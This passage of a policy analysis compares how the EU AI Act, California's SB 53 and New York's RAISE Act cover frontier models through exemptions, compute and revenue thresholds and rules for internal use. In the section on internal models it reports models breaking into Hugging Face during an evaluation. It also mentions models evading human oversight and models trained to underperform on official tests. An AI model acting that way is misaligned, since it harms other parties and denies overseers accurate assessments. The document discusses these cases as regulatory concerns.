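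The other exemption is temporary and covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The EU AI Act's *Recital 25* confirms that this includes "product-oriented research", so a company can spend a year developing a model purely for profit without having any obligations under the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

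Unlike the American fundamental research exclusion, neither exemption depends on whether the researchers intend to publish. Publication can therefore have opposite effects under the two laws. A laboratory that posts a model's weights online takes them out of the EAR, but it may bring the model under the AI Act, which did not apply while the laboratory was testing it in private. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, people affected by the Act have asked for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice.

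The Act also excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A targeting system built only for the French army is outside the Act, however powerful it is. If the developer also sells the system to hospitals, the Act covers those sales. Under export controls, by contrast, a military use is the main reason to refuse a licence. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, warns that the exclusion is hard to apply because national security overlaps with public security, which the Act covers.

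In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, mainly to simplify and postpone other parts. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change these exclusions or the compute threshold for the most powerful models.

### Compute thresholds and open models in Europe

The European Commission's guidelines (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The provider must document how it built the model, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, well above the threshold.

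The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect public safety or the European market on a large scale. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users.

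The EU AI Act's *Article 53* exempts providers of open models from preparing the technical documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Providers lose the exemption if they charge for commercial use, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains, or if they collect users' personal data that they don't strictly need for security.

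The exemption also excludes models with systemic risk. An open model the size of V3 could qualify, but Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, could not. In its 2025 control on model weights, BIS instead exempted published weights of any size.

Many European companies adapt other people's models instead of training their own. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does this takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so a firm in Lyon that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to adapt the model to French law would not become a provider.

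This rule favors developers that start with a very large model. The firm could add almost 4 × 10²⁵ operations to a model trained on 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is about what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. A developer training a model from scratch would face the systemic-risk duties at a quarter of that amount. Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. DeepSeek, for example, made V3's base model far better at mathematics with little extra computing.

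The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure is the limit, so a start-up with almost no sales still risks a €15 million fine. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

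### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law targets catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to the National Law Review.

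Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, and must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report can be very basic. The law firm ZwillGen lists contents such as the developer's website and the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, and to publish a framework that explains how they manage such risks. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A start-up must therefore disclose which languages its model supports, but not whether it has tested the model's ability to help make a weapon. Fines of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large developers.

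New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final text has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. In both states, later training counts towards the compute total, so a developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a first version and 3 × 10²⁵ on improvements exceeds the compute threshold.

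The New York and California laws still differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report most safety incidents, while California gives them 15 days. New York also makes large developers register with the state, but it lacks California's whistleblower protections. New York exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited universities engaged in academic research. California has no such exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

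The first version of New York's law was broader. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies*. It also covered some smaller models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves these out. The National Law Review explains that Governor Hochul had the spending test replaced with a revenue test to match California's law.

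### What a revenue test does

A revenue test assigns duties by a developer's commercial size, whatever its model can do. One good reason for this is that a company with $500 million in sales can afford lawyers and safety staff, and its product's failure would usually harm many customers. Revenue is also easy to check, because accountants already calculate it. The test had a political use as well in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes the new bill as a "very light-touch approach" for the "most powerful and expensive models".

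These reasons all concern cost or reach rather than danger. A developer can train a frontier model before it has any sales, if it has enough money. With H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. A start-up that has raised $1 billion could pay for several such training runs.

The test also applies with a delay. If the start-up earned $20 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028, it would not count as large until January 2029. By then its model could have been in use around the world for a year.

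Revenue can also overstate a developer's importance in AI. The test counts affiliates' revenue, so a supermarket chain's small research subsidiary could count as large because of its parent's grocery sales.

### Four developers under three laws

Suppose four developers each train a language model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and each does part of the work in California, New York and the EU. A university lab uses its model only for scientific research and publishes papers but no weights. A non-profit with an income of $50 million publishes its weights under a free licence. A start-up has raised $3 billion and sells access to its model, but earned $20 million last year. A company with revenues of $20 billion uses its model to write software and run experiments, and never offers it to anyone else.

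The table shows who is covered once New York's law takes effect.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | Exempt | Covered; probably as a large developer if the university's revenue is above $500 million | Exempt |
| Non-profit with open weights | Probably covered, with systemic-risk duties | Covered, with lighter duties | Covered, with lighter duties |
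| Start-up with little revenue | Covered, with systemic-risk duties | Covered, with lighter duties | Covered, with lighter duties |
| Large company, internal use only | Probably covered, but no court has decided | Covered as a large developer, but with no release report | Covered as a large developer, but with no release report |

California's law might impose heavier duties on the university laboratory than on the start-up, even though the laboratory sells nothing and has no outside users. Many universities take in far more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, and the law does not separate that income from the laboratory's. The problem is mostly theoretical for now because few university groups can afford 10²⁶ operations. New York's exemption avoids the problem but, like California's revenue test, does not depend on what the model can do.

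In Europe, whether the Act covers the non-profit depends on what counts as the market. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and a charity could argue that its work is not commercial. But the Act's open-source exemption excludes models with systemic risk, which suggests that its drafters expected to regulate some free models.

With 3 × 10²⁵ operations instead, California and New York would cover none of the four, while the European results would stay the same. Much of the difference between the laws therefore comes from the American threshold being ten times the European one.

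### Dangerous abilities before release

The large company in the last row is the hardest case for laws that grew out of product safety. A model can find vulnerabilities, help design a pathogen or speed up AI research as soon as its training ends, even if no one outside the company uses it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal versions often have fewer safeguards. Companies keep some "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research. They may also let internal systems change code or start new training runs.

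In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, in which the company said that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". That model harmed another company even though no customer had bought it.

Whether the EU Act covers such a model depends on how you read several provisions together. Kwon and Casper note that "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". Recital 97 adds that a developer that builds its own model into such a system should be treated as having placed the model on the market. The same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that do not affect outsiders, but says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Together,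 these provisions make a good argument for covering the large company. However, recitals only guide how a law is interpreted, and a company could reply that a model under evaluation is still in testing, which the Act exempts.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, whether the incidents affected the EU and what the companies have changed. These questions do not settle whether the Act covers internal models, because both companies also sell models in Europe and must answer the Commission's questions about those anyway.

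The California and New York laws expressly mention internal use. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model will get around human oversight inside the company, and the developer must review its assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could let 50 engineers use a model every day for months and still call it an experiment.

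Internal models also change faster than the reports about them. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it did not have to disclose any of them. Both states require summaries every three months, but the summaries do not have to include the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper think that even if the EU Act applies, regulators would see only a general description of the company's safety policy, because the detailed reports are not due until a model goes on the market.

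Regulators also have to know that a model exists before they can ask about it. Customers, journalists and rivals can examine a product on sale, but not a model that stays inside the company. New York's register identifies the large developers active in the state, but not the models they are running. A US Senate bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and weights, but its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the developer releases it outside the company. The voluntary American review of new models has a similar gap, because it begins when a developer is preparing a release.

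Compute thresholds have the advantage of applying before a model is finished. Under California's law, a developer becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, and the European duty to notify can also begin before training ends. But in all three laws, most of the important duties come later or depend on the company's own judgement.

### Regulating by developer or by tested capability

A legislature could regulate the developer as a whole instead of one model at a time. New York's original spending test partly did this by adding up what a company had spent on all its frontier models. It would have covered the start-up with $3 billion, like any other large laboratory, if that spending exceeded $100 million. A company's duties, such as securing its computers and protecting whistleblowers, would also apply continuously, so the exact point at which an experiment became a product would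 matter less.

Spending does not measure how dangerous a model is. At $2 per chip-hour, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training would have cost less than $6 million, so a capable model could fall below a spending threshold. A spending test would also impose the same duties on a company that spent $150 million on a translation model as on one that spent it on a more dangerous model.

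Tests of a model's capabilities come closer than its size to measuring what legislators fear. Kwon and Casper suggest that new duties could begin when tests show that a model is good at deception, can act on its own beyond set limits or has advanced abilities in biology or chemistry. A small distilled model with those abilities would face the same rules as the large one it learned from. Duties could also depend on how a model is used, for example whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure or does important work the company relies on.

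However, someone has to do the testing, and Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* notes that there are few qualified evaluators and no agreed methods, so regulators in one country cannot easily reuse another's results. If developers test their own models, officials have to trust them. A company might even train a model to do badly on the official tests. Unless the law requires tests of every model, officials still need a quick way to choose which ones to examine.

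Defenders of thresholds can reply that a number is clear, easy to apply and hard to dispute. When the Commission published its guidelines, a spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to work out whether their models were covered (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). A developer can calculate its compute before spending any money on training. Checking whether that figure exceeds a threshold such as 10²⁶ is also quick, whereas Anthropic and the Commerce Department took more than two weeks in June to resolve a disagreement over a single safeguard failure.

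That reply assumes officials have the right number. In November, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use as well as test results. Compute should be easier to check than test results, because a large training run produces chip purchase records, cloud invoices and electricity bills, but 36 people cannot audit many data centres.

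A clear threshold can also become outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which dates from 2023. France and Germany had wanted a higher one since at least 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models that have grown past the current level. However, the current threshold already misses efficient models that are dangerous below it, and a higher one would miss more of them.

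The two kinds of test work better together. Regulators can use compute to identify which developers must report to the government and test their models, then use the results to decide what further duties or restrictions apply. The EU Act already allows much of this, because the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold and consider a developer's argument that its model is harmless. California could move in the same direction, since its technology department must recommend any changes to the definitions in SB 53 by 1 January 2027 and annually after that.

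The Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026 but gave lower priority to the other criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).
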